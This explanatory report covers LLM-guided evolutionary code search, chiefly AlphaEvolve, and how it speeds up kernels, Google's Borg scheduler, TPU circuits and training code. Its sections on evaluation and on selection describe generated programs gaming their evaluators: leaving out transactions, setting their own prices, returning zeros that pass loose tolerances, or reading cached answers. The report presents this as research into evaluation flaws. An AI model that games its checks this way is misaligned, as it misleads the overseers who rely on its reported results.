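# LLM-guided code search that optimizes the kernels and infrastructure it runs on

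## What does it mean for a code search to speed up the machinery it runs on?

AlphaEvolve is a system that Google DeepMind built to search for better computer programs. Large language models (LLMs) from Google's Gemini family propose changes to an existing program. Automatic tests score each changed version, and the system bases its next changes on versions that scored well. One of the programs that Google's engineers gave it was part of the code that trains Gemini. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that the search found a faster version, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, and describes this as a case in which Gemini "optimizes its own training process".

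The search changed a rule for splitting up one kind of calculation. Google had to put the new rule into production, and the model that benefits is a later one than the model that wrote the rule. The process still forms a loop, because the search's output feeds back into machinery that searches of this kind depend on. Here, self-acceleration means that a search's output makes the same search, or a later one, run faster or more cheaply.

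### Kernels, training and inference

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator, a chip that does many arithmetic operations at once. The common kind of accelerator is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and Google designs its own kind, the tensor processing unit (TPU). *Local Inference of LLMs on Long Contexts* (2026) explains that a language model on a GPU runs as a long sequence of kernels, which the chip executes largely one after another. The time saved by speeding up one kernel is therefore proportional to that kernel's original share of the total. If a kernel accounts for a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the total falls to 1 − p + p/s of what it was. Making a kernel 1.25 times faster saves 14% of the total if the kernel took 70% of the time, and 1% if it took 5%.

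Matrix multiplication takes by far the largest share of GPU time. A model stores most of what it has learned as tables of numbers, its parameters, and each layer multiplies the incoming data by several of these tables. *AutoKernel* (2026), which describes a system that lets an LLM rewrite kernels overnight, puts matrix multiplications at 60 to 80% of GPU time in large transformers, the standard model design.

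The other compute-heavy operation is attention, which relates each token (a word or a piece of one) to the other tokens in the text. It consists of two matrix multiplications with a normalizing step, the softmax, between them, and the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, compares this computation with that of the other matrix multiplications during training. For a typical layout the ratio is T/8D, where T is the number of tokens in the text and D is the model's width, the number of values that represent each token. At a width of about 8,000, attention needs more computation than the other multiplications only when the text is longer than roughly 64,000 tokens. Most implementations use FlashAttention, which fuses the two multiplications and the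 softmax into a single kernel and so avoids writing the full table of intermediate results to memory.

Memory affects a kernel's running time because a chip has to move data between its main memory and its arithmetic units, though it can usually do this while it computes. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* gives the standard estimate of the minimum running time, which is the longer of two times: the number of arithmetic operations divided by the chip's speed, and the number of bytes moved divided by the memory's bandwidth. Google's TPU v5e chip needs about 240 operations per byte to keep its matrix unit busy. A large multiplication does not fit into the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units, so the kernel cuts it into tiles and loads some of the data more than once. With two-byte numbers, a tile that produces a block of b × c results performs about bc/(b + c) operations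 per byte. A 128 × 128 block gives 64, which would leave the arithmetic units waiting for data most of the time. A 512 × 512 block gives 256, which is just enough if the tile fits in the fast memory.

AlphaEvolve worked on the choice of tile size. The best size depends on the shape of the matrices, what else needs the fast memory, and details of the compiler, the program that translates the code for the chip. Engineers therefore write a heuristic, a rule of thumb in code that picks a tile size for each shape. AlphaEvolve rewrote the heuristic but didn't change the multiplication itself. Novikov and colleagues call the result correct by construction because a bad heuristic could slow the kernel but not change the product it computes.

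Kernels run during both training and inference. In training, a model processes text, a procedure measures the error in its predictions, and the training code adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. Inference is the use of the finished model. By the textbook's count, training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, roughly six operations per parameter instead of two, because the training code must also work backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change.

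*GPU Goldmines* (2026) describes two phases of inference. The model first reads the whole prompt at once, which requires multiplying one matrix by another. It then writes its answer token by token, which requires multiplying a matrix by a single column of numbers. When a chip serves only one user, the writing phase does very little arithmetic for each byte it loads, so a tile size that suits training may be useless there. AlphaEvolve uses inference each time Gemini writes a new version of a program, but it does not train Gemini, so a faster training kernel does not speed up the search that found it.

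### The scheduler

A large computing company also needs a cluster scheduler to decide which machine runs each job. Google's scheduler is part of a system called Borg. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes Borg as running hundreds of thousands of jobs, from many thousands of applications, on clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines. Poor placement wastes capacity. If the jobs on a machine use up its memory while half of its processors are idle, no other job fits, and the idle processors are stranded.

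Borg first determines which machines can run a job and then ranks them. AlphaEvolve found a new ranking formula, a few lines long, that uses the job's processor and memory requirements and what each machine has free. Google adopted the formula and reports, based on measurements afterward, that it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. The formula ranks only machines that can run the job, so this change too is correct by construction.

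### The parts of a search and the line between them

Every system of this kind has five parts. A candidate is a version of a program that the search proposes for scoring. The editable code is the part of the program that the search may rewrite. In AlphaEvolve, the user marks its start and end with special comments, and the code outside them stays fixed. The language model receives earlier candidates with their scores and returns edits. The evaluator, which consists of both code and hardware, tests each candidate for correctness and measures its score. AlphaEvolve's users write this test as a function that returns one or more numbers for the search to maximize. The fifth part is the hardware that runs the language model and the candidates, which may run on different machines.

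A kernel's score is usually its running time, which means little without a baseline, the existing implementation it is compared with. Speedup is the baseline's running time divided by the candidate's, so 2× means the candidate takes half the time. Speedup therefore depends as much on the baseline as on the candidate. Novikov and colleagues compared their tiling heuristic with one that Google's experts had designed; the same heuristic would have shown a larger speedup over a carelessly written one.

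The designers of a search decide which of these parts it may change and which it must take as given. The division between the two is the nominal boundary. It is simple in *AutoKernel*, where the LLM edits a single kernel file and a fixed program checks the result, times it and determines whether the edit stays. In AlphaEvolve, the user sets the boundary for each problem. Novikov and colleagues' diagram of the system shows the human defining the "What?" and the search working out the "How?"

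The boundary between the editable code and the evaluator is nominal because nothing enforces it automatically. A candidate is a running program, and it often runs on the same chip as the code that judges it, sometimes in the same process. *FlashInfer-Bench* (Xing, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for LLM-written kernels, offers a mode that runs every candidate in a separate process and shuts it down afterwards, partly because a candidate might read the correct answers from memory left behind by an earlier computation. Such a candidate would have changed only the code it was allowed to edit.

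### Three distances

A search can speed itself up at different removes, and most of the confusion about AI that "improves itself" comes from running them together.

In the closest case, a search's output speeds up the same run that produced it, for instance when a search finds a faster kernel for the language model that writes its candidates and switches to that kernel at once. How much this would help depends on where the run spends its time. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single candidate. A run with evaluations like that would gain little if Gemini wrote its edits somewhat faster, and would gain more from a faster evaluator.

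Shared infrastructure is further removed from the search. It includes the schedulers, chips, storage systems and serving software that the search uses along with everybody else. The Borg formula is the clearest example. An early version of AlphaEvolve found it, and the announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that it had been in production for over a year by May 2025. Later versions therefore benefited wherever they ran on machines that Borg assigned, but nearly all of the recovered capacity went to Google's other work, or was at least available to it. The same holds for the improvements that Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists, including changes to the next generation of TPUs and to Spanner, a Google database. Chip improvements also take longer to reach the search, since a new design often takes years.

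The longest route goes through the next generation of the model. A faster training kernel makes the next Gemini cheaper to train, or lets Google train it sooner or for longer at the same cost, and a better Gemini then improves AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues report that their system performs better as the underlying model improves. They also suggest a more direct route, training the next models on what AlphaEvolve achieves with the current ones, but they had not yet tried it. They describe the gains so far as "moderate" and say the feedback loops take "on the order of months".

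In most reported cases of self-acceleration, the speedup reaches the search indirectly, through shared infrastructure or the next model. None of the four engineering projects in the AlphaEvolve paper used its result to speed up the run that produced it. The feedback can be more direct, though. Xing and colleagues built a mechanism that finds the fastest kernel to have passed their tests and substitutes it into widely used serving software without changing that software's code. If the model that writes the kernels ran on the same software, it could use a kernel it wrote after the next restart.

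Many of the speedups a code search finds are in systems it does not run on. AlphaEvolve has been generally available to Google's outside customers since July 2026, according to an update to the announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its models. This gain is of much the same type as the one in Gemini's training, but it does not speed up AlphaEvolve.

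### Two ways a measured time can fall

A code search benefits from speeding up its own machinery only if the speedup is real, and timing alone cannot establish that. A program's measured time can fall because it does the required work faster, for example by moving less data or keeping more of the chip busy. It can also fall because the measurement no longer reflects the required work. A kernel may copy leftover answers from memory, skip part of the calculation in a way that the test inputs do not reveal, or return control before the chip has finished, which stops the timer early. Such false speedups disappear under a proper check of correctness, timing and baseline, and several published kernel results have turned out to be false in this way.

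An evaluator has to distinguish between these two automatically, thousands of times. The one that Xing and colleagues built has a fairly typical design. It runs the candidate and a simple reference version on the same inputs and compares the outputs number by number. Each output y must satisfy |y − r| ≤ a + b·|r|, where r is the reference value and a and b set the permitted absolute and relative error. The test allows some error because computers round, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different sums. To time the kernel, the evaluator reserves the GPU so that no other job under its control interferes, runs the kernel a few times to warm up, and averages the times of the runs that follow.

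All of this assumes that someone has decided what work the kernel must do, which is less obvious than it looks. Rounding numbers more coarsely makes kernels faster but less accurate. For kernels that do so by design, Xing and colleagues require only that a set fraction of the outputs, for example 95%, meet the tight error bounds. Whether small errors in the remaining 5% are acceptable depends on the accuracy the model requires. Specialization raises the same difficulty. A kernel may be fast only for the matrix shapes it was tested on, which helps only if those shapes come up in practice. Novikov and colleagues therefore collected real shapes from the kernel's users and kept half of them out of the search to test the finished heuristic.

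Self-acceleration makes the matter harder because a search can reduce its own running time in more than one way. If a search finds a faster kernel inside its editable code and engineers use it to run the next search, the next search gets through more candidates per day. The daily count also rises if a search starts testing each candidate on fewer inputs or raises its own limit on computing time. Lighter testing is not wrong in itself. AlphaEvolve, for example, is designed to require a candidate to do well on small tests before the system spends time on large ones. It is therefore unclear where legitimate self-acceleration ends, and whether the answer depends on which code the search changed, who agreed to the change, or whether the score still measures what it measured before.

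## How does LLM-guided evolutionary code search work?

AlphaEvolve starts from a program that already runs. The code between the user's marker comments is the first version, which must be complete but can be crude. Novikov and colleagues mention one-line functions that return a constant of the right type. The rest of the file is a fixed skeleton that connects the editable code to the user's scoring function, called `evaluate`. For the tile-size heuristic, evaluation means running the kernel on real TPUs and timing it. Because the search maximizes scores, `evaluate` could return the negative of the running time.

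### One turn of the loop

The search then repeats the same few steps until it has used up its budget:

```
store(initial_program, evaluate(initial_program))
while budget remains:
    parent, inspirations = sample(database)
    prompt = build_prompt(parent, inspirations)
    diff   = language_model(prompt)
    child  = apply(diff, parent)
    scores = evaluate(child)
    store(child, scores)
```

The parent is the program that the model must change. The inspirations are other earlier candidates, shown only as a source of ideas. The prompt contains the code and scores of both, instructions on how to format the answer, and any background the user supplies, such as equations or a research paper. AlphaEvolve can also randomly vary the prompt's wording to get more diverse answers, or let an LLM evolve the instructions.

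The model usually outputs a diff, a list of changes to the parent. Each change contains a passage copied exactly from the parent and its replacement, so one diff can alter several distant parts of a long file. For short programs, the model can rewrite the whole block instead. The 2025 system used two Gemini 2.0 models. Flash, the faster one, produced candidates at a high rate, and Pro, the stronger one, contributed occasional better suggestions. The system runs many of these steps in parallel because its designers cared more about the number of ideas tested per unit of budget than about the speed of any one result.

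Improvements accumulate over many turns. For one mathematical problem, AlphaEvolve made 15 successive changes to turn a standard optimization program into its best one, rewriting the optimizer, the starting values and the measure of error.

Evaluation is often the slowest step, so the user can arrange the tests in a cascade, where a candidate reaches each harder stage only if it did well enough in the earlier ones. If a quick test takes one minute, the full test takes an hour, and one candidate in ten passes the quick test, evaluation takes an average of seven minutes per candidate. However, the search loses any candidate that does badly on the early tests but would have done well on the later ones.

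AlphaEvolve can also optimize several scores at once. Novikov and colleagues found that this often improves the result even when the user cares about only one score. They suspect that programs that do well on different measures differ in structure, which gives the model more varied examples to learn from. A separate LLM can grade qualities that are hard to compute, such as a program's simplicity.

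### Why the search keeps programs that are not the best

A search that always picked the fastest program as the parent would soon produce only small variations on one design. A kernel that uses the chip's fast memory in a new way may at first be slower than a well-tuned kernel of the old kind, so this search would discard it. To avoid this, AlphaEvolve's database combines ideas from two older methods, MAP-Elites and islands.

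MAP-Elites sorts programs into cells according to features other than their score and keeps the best program in each cell. A new candidate competes only with the program already in its cell, so a slow kernel that accesses memory in an unusual way stays until a better one of the same type is found. *KernelFoundry* (Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel search built at Intel that uses three features: how the kernel accesses memory, how far its algorithm departs from the original, and how its parallel threads coordinate. Each feature has four levels, which makes 64 cells.

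Islands are populations that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs, so a design that takes over one island can't immediately crowd out the designs on the others.

### FunSearch and the evidence for evolution

AlphaEvolve's direct predecessor is FunSearch. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch as an evolutionary procedure that pairs a pretrained LLM with a systematic evaluator. Novikov and colleagues compare AlphaEvolve and FunSearch as follows.

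| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | one Python function, up to 10–20 lines | whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Answers needed from the LLM | millions | thousands |
| Evaluation of one candidate | at most 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on accelerators |
| Language models | small; larger ones did not help | state of the art; stronger ones help |
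| Scores | one | several |

The drop from millions of candidates to thousands matters most for infrastructure. At 100 hours of computing per candidate, a thousand candidates take 100,000 hours and a million take 100 million. But the two systems differ in too many ways to tell which difference caused the drop.

The ablations, in which Novikov and colleagues switched off one component at a time, are more informative. They used two mathematical problems, tensor decomposition and the kissing number problem. Tensor decomposition is used to find ways to multiply small matrices with fewer multiplications of individual numbers. AlphaEvolve found a method for 4 × 4 complex matrices that needs 48 such multiplications instead of 49. The kissing number problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, one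 more than the previous record.

Five reduced variants of the system all did worse than the full system on tensor decomposition. The first removed evolution, so the model received the same initial program every time. The second gave the model no background on the problem, the third let it rewrite only one function, the fourth removed the evolved instructions, and the fifth used a single small model. On kissing numbers, the team tested only the variants without evolution and without background, and both did worse than the full system. The results are averages over three runs.

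Neither problem is an infrastructure task. Anyone can check exactly how many multiplications a method needs or whether two spheres overlap, but a kernel's running time varies between measurements. The mathematical searches also started from simple programs or constructions, while Google's tiling heuristic had to beat one designed by experts. The team also didn't test removing MAP-Elites and the islands separately, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from diversity and how much from building on good programs.

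### Adapting the loop to kernels

*Kernel-Smith* (Du, Ge and colleagues, 2026) adapts OpenEvolve, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaEvolve, to GPU kernels. The model receives some archived kernels and an operation written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and writes a new kernel for that operation. The evaluator compiles the kernel, compares its output with PyTorch's and times it. The next prompt includes the outcome of each step, the measured times, hardware details and any error messages, so the model gets useful feedback even from a kernel that failed to compile.

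KernelFoundry can add a profile, a measurement of what limits the kernel. It might tell the model that the kernel is waiting for memory while using only 45% of the available bandwidth, and suggest keeping more data in fast memory. KernelFoundry reduces all of this to one number:

- 0 if the kernel does not compile
- 0.1 if it compiles but gives wrong results
- 0.5 + 0.5 · min(1, s/t) if it is correct, where s is the speedup and t is a target, normally 2×

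A correct kernel that takes twice as long as the baseline scores 0.625, more than any incorrect kernel can get, however fast. With the default target, a 3× speedup scores no higher than a 2× speedup.

Timing takes more care than this formula suggests, because launching a small kernel can take longer than the work it does, and repeated measurements differ even on the same hardware. Besides the usual warm-up runs and averaging, Du and colleagues discard outliers and use a GPU feature that replays a recorded sequence of operations. They report that this keeps fluctuations within 1%. Wiedemann and colleagues estimate the kernel's running time, then repeat it for at least a second in total, with several runs between the points where the CPU waits for the GPU.

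Selecting the kernel that measures fastest amplifies the effect of measurement noise. KernelFoundry generates 320 kernels in 40 rounds of eight. If that many equally fast kernels were each measured with a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1%, the apparent winner would on average look almost 3% faster than it is. A kernel that really is 2% faster could lose to it, and the slower kernel could become the parent of the next candidates. Du and colleagues warn that such mistakes compound over the generations.

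The kernel-specific additions seem to help mainly early in the search. On 20 tasks from KernelBench, a standard collection of PyTorch operations to speed up, Wiedemann and colleagues measured an average speedup of 2.06× after 10 rounds with these additions, against 1.48× for plain OpenEvolve. After 40 rounds the averages were 2.73× and 2.54×, but the 2.73× includes an extra stage of parameter tuning. In their ablation, removing hints based on which kinds of change had recently helped lowered the average after 20 rounds from 2.54× to 2.18×, while removing evolved prompts barely changed it. The set of tasks is small, and every variant used an archive of earlier kernels, so the ablation doesn't show how much the archive helps.

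Du and colleagues also trained the model on the steps from earlier searches that had brought the largest gains. In the same 40-round search on KernelBench, the trained model reached an average speedup of 3.70×, compared with 3.33× for Claude Opus 4.6, although Opus produced correct kernels more often (99% against 96%). Both averages count the speedup of any kernel slower than the baseline as zero.

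How much a faster kernel speeds up the whole system depends on the kernel's share of the total running time. One of Kernel-Smith's kernels is now part of SGLang, a program for serving language models. On its own, it ran 4.78 times as fast as the code it replaced, but the time for complete requests fell by less than 2% in 23 of the 24 configurations tested and rose slightly in the other. A kernel for LMDeploy, a similar program, was only 1.36 times as fast as before, yet it raised the throughput of a large DeepSeek model by 2 to 3%. KernelFoundry made one operation in a small Llama model 7.9 times as fast, which shortened a full pass through the model by 8%. This implies that the operation had taken about 9% of the time.

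### Does evolution beat asking again?

All of these systems are based on the assumption that building on earlier candidates helps. The alternative is independent sampling, in which the model writes a new program from the task description each time and the user keeps the best one. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares elaborate pipelines with independent sampling and with a slightly richer method that shows the model some earlier programs that ran successfully. At equal budgets, at least one of the two simple methods matched or beat the elaborate pipeline in every setting. As the paper acknowledges, the richer method is a minimal form of evolution, so the result is stronger evidence against elaborate pipelines than against building on earlier candidates.

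Results also depend on the number of runs and the length of each. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, varied both while testing three evolutionary methods on five tasks. On one task, the method that ranked worst with a single run ranked best with forty. Published comparisons often use a single run of fixed length, which makes their rankings hard to trust.

In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (October 2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues from the same IBM group questioned measuring search budgets by the number of candidates. They replayed the logs of 600 evolutionary runs, 40 for each combination of five tasks and three methods, with 200 candidates per run. For comparison, they sampled 8,000 independent programs per task. An evolutionary candidate used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, because the prompt includes the parent program and part of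 the archive, while an independent program used 4,000 to 6,000. Comparing methods at equal numbers of candidates therefore gives evolution about six times as many tokens.

The main experiment used OpenAI's small model gpt-5-mini, and partial replications used two other small models. The table shows the ratio of evolution's best score to independent sampling's best score at equal token cost, as a range across the three methods.

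| Task | gpt-5-mini | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling for LLM serving (PRISM) | 1.00 | 1.06–1.15 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Sending data between clouds (Cloudcast) | 0.99–1.05 | 1.53–1.59 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Ordering database transactions | 1.02–1.04 | 1.15–1.25 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Packing circles in a square | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Heilbronn problem (spreading points so that no three form a small triangle) | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |

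With gpt-5-mini, evolution won by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations. Oved and colleagues conclude that the margin used to justify these systems is often an accounting artifact, but their results support a weaker claim. After they removed programs that cheated, evolution's average advantage with gpt-5-mini was 9% at equal numbers of candidates and 7% at equal tokens, so it was already small before adjusting for tokens. With Gemini, it was about 30% by either measure. The comparison also covers only about a fifth of the evolutionary data, because the pool of independent programs runs out at that point, when the evolutionary runs were still improving.

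Comparing methods at equal tokens also ignores testing time, which is a problem for kernels. At equal tokens, independent sampling produces about six times as many programs as evolution, and every one needs testing. This hardly matters if a test takes a second on an ordinary processor, but it matters a great deal if each test occupies an accelerator for hours. In that case, comparing equal numbers of candidates may be fairer. None of the five tasks involves writing a kernel, so whether evolution is worthwhile there is still an open question. On present evidence, independent sampling is the better method to try first when tests are quick.

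### What changes from one candidate to the next

A rising score doesn't show whether the search has found a new algorithm or just better settings for an old one. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of 100 rounds each, from four evolutionary systems and five language models. The runs covered six mathematical problems and ten programming-contest problems. An LLM sorted every change into one or more of nine types, and its labels agreed substantially with a human's on a sample of 200.

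The most frequent type of change was hyperparameter tuning, which adjusts the numbers in a program without changing its structure. Other types were more likely to raise the score. Changes aimed at efficiency had 1.6 times the odds of raising it, and changes to the program's architecture had 1.55 times the odds. Adding an external software library had the highest odds, at 3.6 times, but that figure is based on 104 cases in the one category where the LLM's labels did not agree well with the human's.

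Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs and let a conventional optimizer adjust only their numbers, with just 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the whole evolutionary run's best score, so much of the later search on these problems was an inefficient way to tune constants. Kernels also have many constants, such as tile sizes, and KernelFoundry already tunes them separately from writing the code. Its model can write a kernel with adjustable parameters and a list of permitted values, and the evaluator times each combination. Doing this at the end of a search raised the average speedup on two sets of 20 tasks only from 1.20× to 1.24× and from 2.05× to 2.10×. The search may have already found good values, or structure may matter more in kernels. Pelleriti and colleagues tested no kernels, so their result doesn't show which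 explanation is right.

The study also found that, in the median run, about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines that an earlier change in the same line of descent had deleted. This share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. The winning program was typically only four to six changes away from the initial one, so most of the 100 rounds went into branches that did not produce it.

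### Selection favors whatever scores high

The search keeps the highest-scoring candidates, whatever the reason for their scores, and tries so many that it is likely to find even flaws in the evaluator that few candidates exploit. If one candidate in a thousand exploits a flaw, and candidates are independent, a run of 200 has an 18% chance of containing at least one exploit. Forty such runs will almost certainly contain at least one between them. Independent sampling has the same weakness because it also keeps the highest-scoring candidate. Evolutionary search adds to the problem by showing the model the successful exploit as an example of good work.

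In Oved and colleagues' experiment, some programs scored well by exploiting flaws in the evaluators. The database task required programs to schedule 300 transactions so that they finished quickly. The top-scoring program appeared to be five times as good as the best one from independent sampling, but it had scheduled only three transactions. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all left transactions out. When the team counted only programs that scheduled every transaction, the top program's search method fell from 5.06 times independent sampling's best result to 1.02 times. In the cloud task, some programs supplied their own prices for network links, and the simulator used those prices to calculate their costs. The scorer for LLM serving accepted programs that answered only 2% of requests, so a separate check was needed to exclude them. The team found no exploits in the two mathematical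 tasks, where the evaluators validated the programs' output themselves.

Kernel evaluators have similar gaps. Du and colleagues had to add a check for candidates that call the original PyTorch operation. Such candidates pass every correctness test with a speedup of about 1×. KernelBench tolerates an absolute error of 0.01, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes if every correct output is within 0.01 of zero. Wiedemann and colleagues switched to relative error, and 53 of 229 published kernels from Sakana AI's earlier system failed their stricter tests.

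A program can also score well without any trick and still do badly on other tests, because the search has fitted it to the tests used during the search. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the programming-contest results on the organizers' hidden tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve's changes gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while those of another system, ShinkaEvolve, lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

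## What have these systems changed in working data centers, chips and training code?

Novikov and colleagues describe how AlphaEvolve rewrote four parts of Google's computing systems: the ranking formula in the Borg scheduler, the tile-size heuristic for a kernel that trains Gemini, an arithmetic circuit in a TPU, and the compiled code for attention on GPUs. Google put the formula and the heuristic into production and built the circuit change into an upcoming chip. The team reports that the new attention code runs faster but does not report deploying it.

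The ranking formula and the tile-size heuristic are correct by construction. A bad circuit or attention kernel can produce wrong numbers, so those two projects needed correctness checks that the others did not.

### Scheduling jobs

AlphaEvolve's task in Borg was to reduce stranded capacity, the idle processors or memory that no job can use. It could edit only one function, which scores each machine that can run a waiting job. Borg sends the job to the machine with the highest score, although other objectives also affect the choice.

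The function uses two fractions. Let c be the share of the machine's free processors (CPUs) that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve found this formula:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Suppose a job needs 2 CPUs and 4 GB of memory, and two machines have room for it.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 4 CPUs, 8 GB | 20 CPUs, 5 GB |
| c | 2/4 = 0.5 | 2/20 = 0.1 |
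| m | 4/8 = 0.5 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| c + m | 1 | 0.9 |
| m/c + c/m | 1 + 1 = 2 | 8 + 0.125 = 8.125 |
| Score | −3 | −9.025 |

The job goes to machine A. Machine B would have scored better on c + m alone, but the job would take 80% of the free memory there and only 10% of the free CPUs. The two ratios penalize this mismatch. Their sum is at least 2, and it equals 2 only when c = m, meaning the job needs CPUs and memory in the same proportion as the machine has them free.

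The benefit appears if the next job needs, say, 8 CPUs and 2 GB. Only machine B has enough CPUs, and c and m are both 0.4 there, so the score is −2.8. If the earlier job had gone to B, B would have had 18 CPUs but only 1 GB left, and the new job would have fit on neither machine.

Among machines with matching proportions, the ranking depends on c + m, and emptier machines score higher. A machine with 40 CPUs and 80 GB free would score −2.1 for the 2-CPU job, which is higher than A's score. The formula therefore spreads jobs out, whereas a simple packing rule would fill the fullest machine that still has room.

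AlphaEvolve started from the formula already in production. The team scored each candidate in a simulator of Google's data centers, using historical snapshots of workloads and capacity, and then tested the new formula on recent data not used in the search. It beat the production formula, and Google rolled it out to the entire fleet. Measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulator's result that the new formula recovers an average of 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources.

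The measurements after the rollout make this the best supported of the four results. A held-out test can show that a formula fits only the data used in the search, but not that the simulator models the machines wrongly. However, the team published the new formula without the old one, and didn't give an uncertainty range for the 0.7% or explain how it separated the formula's effect from that of other changes in the fleet. The formula is also tailored to Google's mix of jobs and machines, so another company might gain less or nothing from it.

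Google had considered deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to place jobs by trial and error. Novikov and colleagues say they chose AlphaEvolve because its formula performed better and engineers can read it, debug it and predict what it will do.

### Choosing tile sizes for Gemini's training

A tile size for the training kernel is three numbers, M, N and P. To multiply matrix A by matrix B, the kernel multiplies an M × N piece of A by an N × P piece of B and adds the product to an M × P piece of the result. All three pieces share the chip's limited fast memory, and large pieces can also divide the matrix unevenly. If a matrix has 640 rows and M is 512, two tiles cover 1,024 rows, and more than a third of the work would be on padding if the kernel pads incomplete tiles. Setting M to 320 would avoid padding but might suit the chip's matrix unit less well.

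Engineers had two ways to choose tile sizes. An automatic tuner can time many sizes for a given matrix shape, but researchers have to stop and rerun it whenever a shape changes. A hand-written heuristic covers every shape, but writing a good one takes deep knowledge of both the kernel and the chip. AlphaEvolve used timings on real TPUs, as a tuner does, to write a heuristic that also covers shapes it has not timed.

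The new heuristic made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' heuristic, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. These two figures imply that the kernel had taken about 5% of the training time, since 0.05 × (1 − 1/1.23) is roughly 0.01. This is far less than the 60 to 80% that *AutoKernel* gives for all matrix multiplications in large transformers, so AlphaEvolve must have improved one kernel among several.

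Novikov and colleagues report only an average speedup, with no separate figure for the half of the matrix shapes held out from the search. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the speedup carries over to new shapes. The paper also calls the 1% a "corresponding" reduction without saying whether it was measured in full training runs or calculated from the kernel's share of training time.

The search also saved engineering time. According to the paper, tuning such a kernel had taken several months of dedicated work, while AlphaEvolve took days. In an announcement the same week, Novikov and colleagues put the experts' effort at weeks. Either saving could be worth more to Google than the 1%, because engineers must repeat the task for every new chip.

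### Removing bits from a chip circuit

Chip designers describe a circuit in Verilog, a language that resembles ordinary program code, and synthesis software turns the description into logic gates. AlphaEvolve could edit the Verilog for an already heavily optimized arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit, to reduce the circuit's area and power consumption without changing what it computes. The final version had to pass formal checks of its function, and the TPU's designers also validated the change.

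AlphaEvolve found a simple circuit rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. The paper does not specify which bits, but as an example of how a circuit can have too many, the sum of two 8-bit numbers always fits in 9 bits, so a circuit that reserves 12 bits for it would have three unnecessary ones.

Novikov and colleagues give no figure for the area or power saved. They acknowledge that the synthesis tools made the same improvement independently, so the finished chip may be no better than it would have been without AlphaEvolve. Designers did get the improvement earlier, in source code they can read.

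Google's later claims are bolder. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria wrote in December 2025 that AlphaEvolve had accelerated the design of the next TPUs by discovering more efficient circuits, but the paper they cited describes only this one circuit. In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing TPUs. They quoted Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, on a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the next generation of chips. Removing spare bits hardly fits that description, so Dean may have meant another circuit, but Novikov and colleagues neither described it nor said what it saves.

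### Editing compiled attention code

In the attention project, AlphaEvolve could change the intermediate code that Google's XLA compiler produces as it translates a model's code for a particular chip. Engineers use this intermediate code for debugging but rarely edit it by hand, and the compiler has already optimized it. The project covered a FlashAttention kernel and the steps that prepare its inputs and process its outputs, in one configuration of a transformer that Google uses for inference on GPUs.

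The evaluator scored each candidate by the running time of the whole module and compared its output with that of the unmodified code on random inputs. This comparison catches most errors but can miss a fault that only a rare input triggers. Human experts therefore examined the final version and confirmed that it was correct for every possible input, a check that would be impractical for thousands of candidates.

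The kernel became 32% faster and the surrounding code 15% faster, so the speedup of the whole module lies between the two. Novikov and colleagues announced a speedup of "up to" 32.5%, which sounds like the best of several results, but in the paper they mention only one configuration and give no evidence for other text lengths, models or chips. They present the result as a sign that compilers could one day adopt such optimizations.

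### AlphaEvolve's record in 2026

The May 2026 account adds several infrastructure results, each described in a sentence or two. Technical papers appear to describe two of these projects, one on processor caches and one on compilers. The account's acknowledgments include several authors of both.

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds data a processor is likely to need again. When the cache is full, a replacement policy determines which data to remove. According to the account, AlphaEvolve found better policies in two days, where people had previously needed months. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. AlphaEvolve started from Mockingjay, the best published policy, and edited the policy's C++ code inside ChampSim, a widely used processor simulator. The score was the number of instructions the simulated processor completed per clock cycle.

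In two days it found a policy that beat the previous best by 5.3% on a simulated multi-core processor running public recordings of Google workloads. On SPEC 2006, an older standard set of test programs, it gained 0.9% on a single core after 18 days of searching. Researchers have spent years designing policies for SPEC, and Mockingjay had improved on an earlier leading policy by only 1.2% in the comparable test, so 0.9% is respectable. The gain on the Google workloads was probably larger partly because fewer people had worked on them.

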